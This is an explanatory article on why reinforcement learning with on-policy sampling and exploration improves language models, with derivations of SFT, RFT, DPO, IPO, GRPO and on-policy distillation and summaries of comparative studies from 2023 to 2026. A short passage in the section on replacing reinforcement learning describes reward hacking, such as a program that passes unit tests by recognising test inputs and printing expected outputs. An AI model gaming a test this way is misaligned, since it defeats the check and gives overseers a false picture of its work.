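# On-policy sampling and exploration: what reinforcement learning gives language models that offline training does not

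## What on-policy sampling and exploration are

A large language model first learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large amount of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions or solve problems in mathematics and programming. One way to do this is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Most alternatives start from a fixed collection of answers. On-policy sampling means drawing the training answers from the current version of the model being trained. Exploration means producing and learning from answers that the current model would rarely or never give. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes to the benefit of reinforcement learning, and about whether a cheaper or safer procedure could provide the same benefit.

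### The model as a policy

In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A language model fits the description without much forcing. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns to any answer $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ the probability

$$\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\times\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,\,y_1)\times\cdots\times\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1}),$$

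where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The formulas below shorten this product to $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ and write $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the prompt plus the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, add that the language setting is unusually tidy, because the next situation is just the old text with one more token on the end. A robot can push a door and find it locked; a model writing a proof meets no such surprises, and all the randomness sits in its own choice of tokens. A trainer can therefore put the same prompt to the model eight times, or a thousand, and get a fair picture of what it would do.

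The score usually comes once, at the end of the answer. A program that computes the score is called a verifier, and it sets $r(x,y)$ to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In mathematics the verifier compares the final result with a known one, and in programming it runs unit tests. Reinforcement learning with such scores is called RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), and it was the main training approach behind the reasoning models o1, from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-R1. The verifier checks only the end product, so a muddled argument that reaches the right number gets the same score of 1 as a sound argument.

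The literature uses two distinctions that people often merge but Zhao and colleagues keep separate. The first is the source of the answers. On-policy answers come from the current model, while off-policy answers come from elsewhere, such as an older version of the model, another model or a person. The second is whether the data stay fixed. Offline training generates the answers once, online training generates new ones at every update, and semi-online training does so after a set number of updates. A dataset of the model's own samples is on-policy when collected and becomes increasingly off-policy as the model changes.

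### Three choices behind every method

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the algorithm GRPO, puts the competing methods into one form. Each of them moves the parameters along a weighted average of directions that raise the log-probability of training answers:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|y|}\sum_t c(x,y,t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

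Designing a method then means choosing where the answers in $\mathcal{D}$ come from, what signal scores them, and which loss turns the score into the weight $c$. The formulas below omit averaging over tokens where it doesn't matter.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives every answer in the dataset the weight 1:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) has the starting model $\pi_0$ write the answers and lets the verifier filter them:

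$$L_{\text{RFT}}=-\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_0}\big[r(x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The loss function stays the same if the current model $\pi_\theta$ supplies the samples instead of $\pi_0$. *DeepSeekMath* calls the version that uses the current model online RFT. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studies the iterated form under the name RAFT, which samples from the model, filters the samples, fine-tunes on those that remain, and samples again from the fine-tuned model.

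Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) takes more explaining. Reinforcement learning from human feedback had a standard objective, which is to maximise the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence (a measure of distance between distributions) from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model at the start. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin from its known solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$. The constant $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer, which makes it far too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. If the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards (the Bradley-Terry model), then $Z$ cancels, and a plain classification loss on pairs remains:

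$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big).$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ is the rejected one. Training requires no separate reward model and no sampling. In the original recipe, the reference model generates both answers before training.

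GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt from the current model and scores each against its companions:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The quantity $A_i$ is the advantage. GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of comparable size to predict how much reward to expect; GRPO uses the group's average for that purpose. The full objective is

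$$J_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac1G\sum_{i}\tfrac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of a token under the current model divided by its probability under the version that sampled it. The ratio and the clipping matter when a trainer makes several updates on one batch. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token from a good answer stops contributing once it has become 1.2 times as likely as it was at sampling time. Strictly on-policy training, as Xiong and colleagues note, requires new samples after every single gradient step, and in that case the ratio is 1 and the clip does nothing.

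Distillation replaces the verifier with a teacher model. In the simplest version the teacher writes answers and the student does SFT on them. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, had the student write the answers and compared the two models' next-token probabilities at every position of the student's text. In its now common form the objective minimises

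$$L_{\text{OPD}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_S}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

with $\pi_S$ for the student and $\pi_T$ for the teacher. This is the reverse KL, which weights disagreements by the student's probabilities; the forward KL swaps the two models and weights by the teacher's.

The direction of the KL divergence can change which student scores better. Suppose the teacher gives 49% to each of two good continuations and 2% to a bad one. One student puts 98% on the first good continuation and 1% on each of the others, while another spreads its probability evenly over all three. The forward KL is 1.58 for the first student and 0.32 for the second, so the second scores much better. The reverse KL is 0.63 for the first and 0.68 for the second, so the first scores slightly better. It nearly drops a good continuation, but the second gives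 a third of its probability to the bad one. The direction can be chosen separately from who writes the training text, and *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) sets out on-policy and off-policy versions of both divergences.

| Method | Who writes the answers | What scores them | Weight on the log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model | Nothing during training | 1 |
| RFT | The starting model, once | Verifier | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
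| Online RFT | The current model | Verifier | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
| DPO | The starting model, once | A rater or verifier, on pairs | Positive for the preferred answer, negative for the rejected one |
| GRPO | The current model | Verifier or reward model | The advantage $A_i$ |
| On-policy distillation | The current student | Teacher, at each token | $\log\pi_T-\log\pi_S$ |

### One prompt, eight answers

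Suppose a model answers the prompt "What is the remainder when 7 to the power 100 is divided by 5?" eight times, and two of the eight responses give the correct answer, 1.

SFT does not use the eight samples. It raises the probability of whatever solution is in the dataset, and outside data has the advantage that it can include solutions this model would have produced only once in a billion attempts.

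RFT discards the six incorrect answers and raises the probability of the two correct ones. If one of those contains nonsensical reasoning, RFT reinforces that reasoning too.

DPO can form twelve pairs by matching each of the two correct answers with each of the six wrong ones. For each pair, the gradient pushes the probability of the correct answer up and that of the wrong one down, with a weight that depends on how badly the model currently ranks them. At the start the model equals its reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the sigmoid factor in the weight is 0.5 for every pair. With $\beta=0.1$, that factor falls to about 0.12 once training has widened the gap between a pair's log-ratios to 20, so pairs the model still ranks wrongly get more weight. The twelve pairs stay the same throughout training, even as the model's own answers change.

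For GRPO the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$. Each correct answer gets $(1-0.25)/0.433\approx+1.73$ and each wrong one $(0-0.25)/0.433\approx-0.58$, and the eight advantages sum to zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the whole update on the prompt simplifies. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, it equals

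$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar g_+-\bar g_-),$$

where $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability over the correct and the wrong answers. The factor in front is the standard deviation itself, 0.433 in this case. The identity holds for 0-or-1 rewards and a first, strictly on-policy step, with clipping and the KL term left aside.

| Correct out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Size factor of the update |
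|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.331 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.433 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.500 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.331 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A lone success among eight gets the largest individual weight, +2.65, because advantages are divided by the standard deviation, an effect the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes. In the top and bottom rows, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient. This is true when all eight answers are wrong, even if a human tutor might find the failures instructive. The KL term, if the trainer keeps one, can still act on such a prompt, but only by pulling the model back toward the reference.

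Such groups, in which all samples succeed or all fail, are common. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, this happens to a group of $G$ samples with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. With eight samples, that is about 10% at $p=0.25$ and 92% at $p=0.01$. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with 64 logged attempts at each by the model Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight, 44% of the prompts would give no gradient. This figure is for one fixed model on one problem set, and it changes during training as the model learns to solve more prompts.

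The six negative weights add less than they appear to. Probabilities sum to one, so raising the two correct answers already lowers the rest. Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged and reduces its variance, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled answer, a standard result that Bay and Yearick restate. So with fresh samples, online RFT (averaged over all eight answers) and GRPO without the division move the model in the same direction on average, but differ in how noisy each step is. The division changes how much each prompt counts. If the samples are stale and nothing corrects for their age, the equivalence no longer holds, and the weights on the wrong answers also affect the average direction.

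On-policy distillation uses all eight answers without checking which are correct. *Muted Distillation* (2026) writes the method's gradient as a policy gradient in which each token has its own advantage, the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's. A mistaken token to which the student gives 60% and the teacher 5% gets an advantage of about −2.5, while a token to which the student gives 50% and the teacher 90% gets about +0.6. The student can therefore learn even when all eight answers are wrong, provided a competent teacher exists. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes SFT as off-policy with a dense signal, reinforcement learning as on-policy with a sparse signal, and on-policy distillation as on-policy with a dense signal.

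### Four properties that online reinforcement learning bundles

Switching from SFT on a fixed dataset to GRPO changes at least four things at once. The following sections examine each change separately.

The answers now come from the model itself. This is already true of RFT, so comparing RFT with SFT on correct solutions from another source isolates the effect of this difference fairly well.

The answers are also sampled from the current version of the model as training changes it. Comparing RFT with online RFT isolates the effect of this, because the two use the same loss and differ only in how old their samples are. DPO allows the same test if the trainer collects new pairs from intermediate versions of the model.

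The update also uses wrong answers. Comparing Online RFT with GRPO is the obvious way to measure their effect, but the comparison is imperfect because GRPO also changes the weight of each prompt and drops groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

The last property is the chance, though not the guarantee, of finding a rare answer and making it common. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight contains a success 0.8% of the time, so a trainer would go through about 125 groups on that prompt before seeing one. An answer can be this rare even when each step is fairly likely. A solution with ten decisive steps, each of which the model gets right half the time, appears about once in a thousand attempts. If training on other prompts raises each step to 80%, the solution appears about once in nine. Zhao and colleagues make a related distinction between reaching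 a useful intermediate state and choosing the right token once there. Yang and colleagues treat exploration as a separate design stage, with tools that include the sampling temperature (which flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities), bonuses for randomness and tree search.

The usual measure of a model's reach is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A problem with success probability $p$ contributes $1-(1-p)^k$ on average, so the example prompt, taking $p$ as 0.25, contributes 0.25 at $k=1$ and 0.90 at $k=8$. Evaluators who draw $n$ answers and find $c$ correct can estimate a problem's contribution as $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. A model that solves every problem half the time and a model that always solves half the problems and never the other half both score 50% at pass@1. At pass@8, the first scores 99.6% and the second still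 scores 50%. Pass@k at large $k$ also counts lucky guesses as successes, which matters on problems with short numerical answers.

Coverage, the corresponding property of the training data, is how much probability the source of the data gives to the answers that a good policy would give. One measure is the ratio $\pi^*(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$, where $\pi^*$ is the good policy and $\mu$ is the source. If a good policy would give some answer half the time and the source produces it once in 2,000 samples, the ratio is 1,000, and a dataset with a few samples per prompt will almost certainly lack that answer. The dataset fixes the coverage of offline methods. Online sampling can improve its coverage as the model gets better, but it starts from what the base model (the model before the training stage in question) already produces.

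### Why people want to replace reinforcement learning

One worry is that optimising a reward teaches a model to exploit it. Yang and colleagues describe reward hacking as the policy's use of unintended shortcuts in the specified reward. For example, a program can pass every unit test by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs. With a learned reward model, the policy may drift into text that the reward model no longer scores accurately, which Rafailov and colleagues give as a reason for the KL penalty. Changing the loss does not fully prevent reward hacking. RFT's filter would also accept the cheating program, and DPO, by its derivation, optimises the same penalised reward. Online training differs mainly in the number of attempts it makes. It can find an exploit, make it frequent and refine it, while a dataset collected once contains only the exploits that the starting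 model happened to produce.

Another complaint is that reinforcement learning is unstable. Rafailov and colleagues called reinforcement learning from human feedback "a complex and often unstable procedure", referring to pipelines with a learned reward model and PPO. GRPO with a verifier needs neither the reward model nor PPO's second network, so part of the criticism that applied in 2023 no longer does. But Xiong and colleagues warn that correcting for old samples still produces high variance when the current model differs greatly from the one that generated them.

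On-policy sampling also takes compute to generate answers during training. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question from a pool of about 144,000 questions, so a single pass over the pool would take about 9.2 million answers. An offline method can use answers that were generated once, and other teams can reuse them. Rafailov and colleagues intended DPO to be run on public preference datasets, whose answers usually come from another model. To reduce the mismatch, they proposed first fine-tuning the model on the preferred answers and using the result as the reference model.

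## Offline preference training falls behind online training, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 DPO gave developers a reason to stop sampling answers during training, because in theory it could reach the same optimum as reinforcement learning from human feedback without them. DPO and similar methods often led academic benchmarks, as Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) observed in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, although the best-known products, ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with PPO.

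Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, explained why online preference training could not be assumed to have an advantage over offline training. In most reinforcement learning, each new attempt earns a true reward. Online preference training usually scores new samples with a reward model, which developers fit to a dataset of human preferences. Offline training uses the same dataset directly, so the new samples in an online run add no human judgements that offline training lacks.

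Three papers from April and May 2024 tested whether the sampling mattered after all.

### Tuned PPO against DPO

Xu and colleagues began with a weakness in DPO's loss, which depends only on the answers in the dataset. Suppose the reference model gives 50% to each of two answers and nothing to a third, and the dataset holds a single pair in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$. If $a$ and $b$ are the trained model's probabilities for those two answers, the loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$, which reaches its minimum whenever $b=0$. A model that gives 10% to $y_1$ and 90% to the third, unrated answer therefore minimizes the loss. PPO could not produce this model, because its KL penalty applies to whatever the policy writes and becomes infinite for an answer that the reference model never gives. Real language models give every answer some probability, so in practice the penalty would be finite, but it would still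 discourage the shift toward the third answer.

The same problem appeared when Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset of answer pairs with ratings for helpfulness and safety. The starting model had been trained on a different instruction dataset, and 41.6% of its answers were safe. DPO raised that to 55.4% and PPO to 99.5%. Fine-tuning the model on SafeRLHF's safe answers before DPO, which brought it closer to the preference data, gave 71.8%. They then tried iterative DPO, in which each round has the current model write new answers, a learned reward model label them, and DPO train on the new pairs. The safety rate was 86.7% after one round and 99.9% after four. But helpfulness stayed about 3 points below the benchmark's own released model, while PPO from the same safety-tuned start scored 4.47 points above the released model.

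On other tasks the ranking of the methods depended on what the model had to do:

| Method | Dialogue reward, Llama-2-7B | APPS introductory, Code Llama 34B | APPS competition, Code Llama 34B | CodeContests, Code Llama 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 0.611 | – | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

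The dialogue score comes from a reward model that was not used in training. APPS and CodeContests are sets of competitive programming problems. The APPS figures are pass@5. For CodeContests, the model writes 1,000 programs per problem and submits ten of them after they are checked against the public tests.

In dialogue, iterative DPO closed about 63% of the gap between offline DPO and PPO, which suggests that much of the gap came from the old data. In programming, it did worse than the SFT model it started from, even though the unit tests provided almost perfect labels. Fresh samples were clearly not enough there, although some of the preferred answers didn't come from the model. It wrote five programs per APPS problem, and when all five failed, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred answer. On hard problems, many of the pairs presumably contrasted someone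 else's program with the model's own.

PPO's better results also depended on tuning. With a batch size of 64 and without normalised advantages or a slowly updated reference model, PPO reached only 18.0% on the introductory APPS problems, far below iterative DPO's 34.2%. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, even tuned PPO scored 29.4%, slightly below SFT's 30.0%. Xu and colleagues compared complete recipes that differ in their losses, reward signals and sampling schedules, so their results don't show how much the sampling contributed.

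### Changing only the age of the samples

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, isolated the effect of sample age more cleanly by keeping the algorithm the same and changing how many answers the model drew before each round of updates. In their PPO runs, each gradient step used 64 answers, and each answer was used once. Every step is therefore on-policy if the model draws 64 answers at a time, but if it draws 256, the last of the four steps uses answers from a model three updates old.

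The experiments used artificial tasks that varied how far the best answers lay from what the starting model usually wrote. The first task rewarded the shortest possible answers, which the starting model rarely gave, and training on more recent samples led to faster learning and shorter answers. The second rewarded answers close to the dataset's average length of 203, which the model already tended to produce, and the age of the samples made almost no difference. The third truncated 95% of the answers in the preference data, so that the data no longer resembled the model's own writing. More recent samples helped there too, and the differences in the learned reward were larger than in the first task.

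The result also held on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference training, with a model of 1.4 billion parameters. Older samples lowered the final reward both for REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, and for SFT with higher weights on better answers. So the benefit of fresh samples did not depend on PPO or negative weights.

Negative weights also helped without on-policy sampling. Among offline methods, DPO did better than SFT on the preferred answers, including in a test with a larger model, Mistral-7B. Tajwar and colleagues then combined negative weights with on-policy sampling by running DPO on pairs drawn from the current model. On the artificial tasks where good answers were rare, this beat both offline DPO and PPO. Xu and colleagues found the reverse in programming, and Tajwar and colleagues warn against expecting on-policy DPO to do best on every task.

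Two explanations for online training's advantage had still not been separated. A model that keeps sampling trains on many more answers than a fixed dataset contains, and those answers are ones it is likely to write at that point in training. Changing how often new answers are sampled changes both the number of answers and how likely the model is to write them when it trains on them.

### The same loss, online and offline

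Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, designed their study to pull such explanations apart. They removed the difference in loss by using Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a close relative of DPO, for both kinds of training. IPO minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big]-\frac12\Big)^2.$$

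DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios widens. IPO's loss for a pair is zero when the gap equals a target, which is 5 at the study's standard setting of $\beta=0.1$.

A preference model with 11 billion parameters replaced human raters, both to relabel every dataset at the start and to evaluate the trained policies at the end. The offline runs applied IPO directly to the relabelled data. For the online runs, a smaller preference model with 770 million parameters was trained on the relabelled pairs. The policy, which was the same size, generated two answers to a prompt, the small preference model selected the better one, and IPO updated the policy on that pair. The offline runs therefore had more accurate labels, because the small preference model made mistakes that the large one did not.

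One method might look better than another only because it was trained for longer and moved further from the starting model. Tang and colleagues therefore plotted performance against the KL divergence from that model. They measured performance as the win rate against a fixed strong policy on 2,048 prompts. The four datasets covered summarisation (from OpenAI), helpfulness and harmlessness (both from Anthropic), and comparisons from Chat Arena, where users vote between two chatbots.

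All the curves rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model. The answers improved at first, but then the policy began to exploit errors in what it was optimising. The online runs generally scored higher at the same KL divergence, and their best scores were higher on all four datasets, with larger differences for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. More tuning of the online runs doesn't seem to explain this. They used one configuration throughout, which earlier work had tuned on the summarisation task, while the offline results came from a sweep over learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths. The plots leave out the extra compute that online training needs.

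### Five explanations for the gap

Online training might have done better because it covered a wider range of answers. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair that an online run had generated, in batches of 32 over 4,000 steps, and used the whole collection as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected, since the starting model, data and updates were the same. They then shuffled the pairs, keeping the same answers and labels, so that the model could train on an answer long before or after the stage at which it would have generated it. Offline training on the shuffled data improved little over training on the ordinary dataset, except on Chat Arena, where it came much closer to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the data doesn't have to match the policy exactly.

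Poor answers in the original datasets could also have held the offline runs back. Tang and colleagues replaced those datasets with pairs of answers generated by the strong final online policy and labelled by the large preference model. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting model. IPO's theory predicts that the trained policy will improve on the one that generated the data, but it assumes that the generating policy gives some probability to every possible answer. A finite dataset from a specialised policy covers only a small region of the possible answers.

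IPO trains the policy to classify answer pairs, so a third possible explanation was that the separate preference model used in online training is a better classifier. The preference model was more accurate, with a training accuracy of roughly 70 to 90% against a peak of about 70% for the offline policies. But among the offline runs, accuracy was a poor predictor of the win rate. The online policies wrote better answers, yet they classified slightly under 50% of the dataset's pairs correctly, which is about chance. A policy can become a better classifier without writing better answers because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios. If training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and that of the rejected answer by 7, the gap is 5 and the loss is zero, yet the model has become about seven times less likely to write the preferred answer. Tang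 and colleagues saw the preferred answer's probability fall in all their runs, most steeply in the offline ones.

To test whether the gap came from losses that push rejected answers down, Tang and colleagues switched to plain SFT on the better answer of each pair. Online training kept its advantage on two datasets and lost it on Chat Arena. But with this loss, training on the shuffled online data worked about as well as the online run itself. Coverage could therefore explain most of the gap for SFT on winners, though not for IPO. This is an exception to the paper's general conclusion, and it suggests that old answers do more damage when the loss also pushes rejected answers down.

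Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) proved in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that, under mild assumptions, training with losses like DPO and IPO cannot improve a model on prompts where it is weak without making it worse on prompts where it was already optimal. This flaw in the losses may well hurt offline methods, but it can't by itself explain the gap that Tang and colleagues measured, since they used IPO for both online and offline training. Hu and colleagues acknowledged the evidence for online training but still defended work on offline methods.

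Tests with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters gave little support to the remaining hypothesis, that larger models would make sampling unnecessary. The gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank only slowly as models grew. Offline training on shuffled online data caught up faster on two of the three datasets tested, so coverage may explain more of the difference in large models than in small ones.

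Offline training improved when its data was close to the starting model. Tang and colleagues built pairs from answers by the starting model and by the online policy after 800 and 4,000 steps. Pairs that included an answer from the starting model worked better than pairs from the two later policies, and a bigger contrast between the two answers did not help by itself. The original datasets were also hard to beat, and they too were close to the starting model, because Tang and colleagues had first fine-tuned it on both answers of every pair. The offline runs therefore did worse than the online runs even under fairly favourable conditions. When a developer applies DPO to public pairs from unrelated models, the data is further from the starting model.

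Tang and colleagues noted that an offline loss with regularly updated data is effectively an online method, and they did not conclude that offline losses must fail. The practical advice is to take more care over where the pairs come from. They also listed limits of the study: the datasets were public, the artificial setup may have changed how hard the reward was to learn, and none of the models was state of the art even in 2024. They left for later work how the result depends on the quality of the starting model, which turned out to matter a good deal.

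### When other models' answers work better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained five models with two consecutive rounds of DPO. Each round used either off-policy pairs, taken from a public dataset of answers by several other language models, or on-policy pairs, made of two new answers to each prompt from the model at the start of that round. Both kinds of pairs used the same prompts, and the same small preference model, PairRM, labelled them all. Because the on-policy answers were refreshed only once per round, the on-policy training amounts to semi-online DPO with very few refreshes.

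The scores below are percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length. In this benchmark, a GPT-4 model compares the trained model's answers to 805 prompts with reference answers.

| Data in round 1, then round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 | 5.41 | 1.81 |
| Off-policy | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 | 7.24 | 1.28 |
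| On-policy | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 | 4.85 | 1.02 |
| Off-policy, off-policy | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 | 9.27 | 2.51 |
| Off-policy, on-policy | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 | 7.65 | 2.01 |
| On-policy, off-policy | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 | 7.08 | 2.79 |
| On-policy, on-policy | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 | 5.75 | 2.21 |

Llama-3, which had already gone through preference training before the experiment, gained more from its own answers in every comparison. Zephyr had only had SFT, and at first it gained more than twice as much from other models' answers. After one round on those, training on its own answers added 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 for another off-policy round. It reached 33.28 with an off-policy round followed by an on-policy one, but only 19.16 with two on-policy rounds. The three weakest models always did better with other models' answers, but the differences were small. At a win rate of 5%, 805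 prompts give a sampling error of nearly a point, so the consistent direction across many comparisons is better evidence than any single one.

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. A model that performs poorly rarely writes good answers, so it learns little from comparing its own samples and needs diverse pairs to learn what people prefer. Once it can write reasonable answers, the quality of the pairs matters more than their diversity. To separate the effects of quality and diversity from the effect of which model wrote the answers, they trained Zephyr on pairs from Llama-3. These pairs were off-policy for Zephyr, and they were better but less diverse than the public pairs. Diversity here means only the difference in log-probability between the two answers in a pair. Training the original Zephyr model on the Llama-3 pairs added 5.4 points, while training it on the public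 pairs added 12.7. After a round on the public pairs, training on the Llama-3 pairs added 8.6 points and training on the public pairs added 3.0.

The experiment supports the account, but closeness to the policy still seems to matter. In the second round, training Zephyr on its own answers added 12.5 points, about four more than training it on Llama-3's. Zephyr scored lower on the benchmark than Llama-3 at that stage, so its answers were probably not better, and it seems to have helped that Zephyr wrote them itself.

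The off-policy pairs in this study also differ from those of Tang and colleagues. Tang's datasets were close to the starting model by construction, while the public pairs here included answers from much stronger models, such as GPT-4. These pairs give a weak model answers that it would almost never sample itself. Two of its own attempts may both be bad, and ranking one above the other does not provide the missing good answer. Tajwar and colleagues had found fresh sampling most useful when good answers were unlikely under the starting model, but their good answers were short ones, which a model could approach gradually by writing slightly less with each update.

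Sun and colleagues propose a test for choosing between on-policy and off-policy data. The current model answers 2,000 prompts, and a preference model compares its answers with the off-policy ones for the same prompts. If the off-policy answers win more often, the developer trains on those, and otherwise on the model's own. The test takes about 3% of a training epoch, and its result was correct for Llama-3, Phi-2 and the original Zephyr. It was wrong for a Zephyr model that had already been through one on-policy round. The result favored more on-policy data, which added 5.5 points, while the off-policy pairs added 8.5.

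## Why a model's own samples help when they add no new labels

In the comparisons of 2024, online preference training did better than offline training even though its new samples added no human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) explain why this is puzzling in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. The data-processing inequality from information theory shows that no computation on a dataset can yield more information about its source than the dataset contains. Fitting a reward model to human preferences can therefore lose some of the information in them, and sampling from the policy can't restore it. Offline training tends to produce the worse model even though it starts with at least as much information about what people want.

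### Two routes that should lead to the same model

Swamy and colleagues first prove that, under ideal conditions, online and offline training end at the same policy. In the simplest case, with no reference model, online training starts by finding the reward function $r$ that makes the recorded preferences most likely under the Bradley-Terry model. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward plus entropy (a measure of how random the policy is), which is $\pi(y\mid x)=\exp(r(x,y))/Z(x)$. If every reward function the trainer considers is the log-probability of an answer under some policy, the exponential turns the best-fitting reward back into the policy it came from. Offline training searches over policies directly and finds the same one, because it maximises the same likelihood over the same functions. A similar theorem links DPO to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty,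 provided that the model can represent the best-fitting policies.

The proof requires exact optimisation and a reward model that can express the same functions as the policy. The second condition is plausible because developers usually build a reward model by replacing the last layer of the policy's network.

To see whether the equivalence survives in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. Offline and online runs used the same DPO loss and the same settings. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same human preferences. For the online runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model's favourite and least favourite became a training pair. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o judged better than a human-written one:

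| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on human preferences, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO on human preferences, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO from the SFT model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| DPO on human preferences, then online DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO from the SFT model took as many gradient steps as one pass of offline DPO and scored about six points higher with either model. Although the method is called online, the policy wrote all its summaries in one batch before the update. The experiment therefore tests whether training on the model's own answers helps, not how often to refresh them. Unlike the human-labelled pairs, the online pairs also came from the extremes of 25 attempts.

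### Explanations that only partly fit

Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy sampling is valuable in itself, but Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how it helps. The reward model only predicts the labels of the new samples, and one could in principle calculate the best policy from the reward model without drawing any samples. The samples therefore add no new information, but they may still help computationally, because for a real language model that calculation would have to cover every possible answer.

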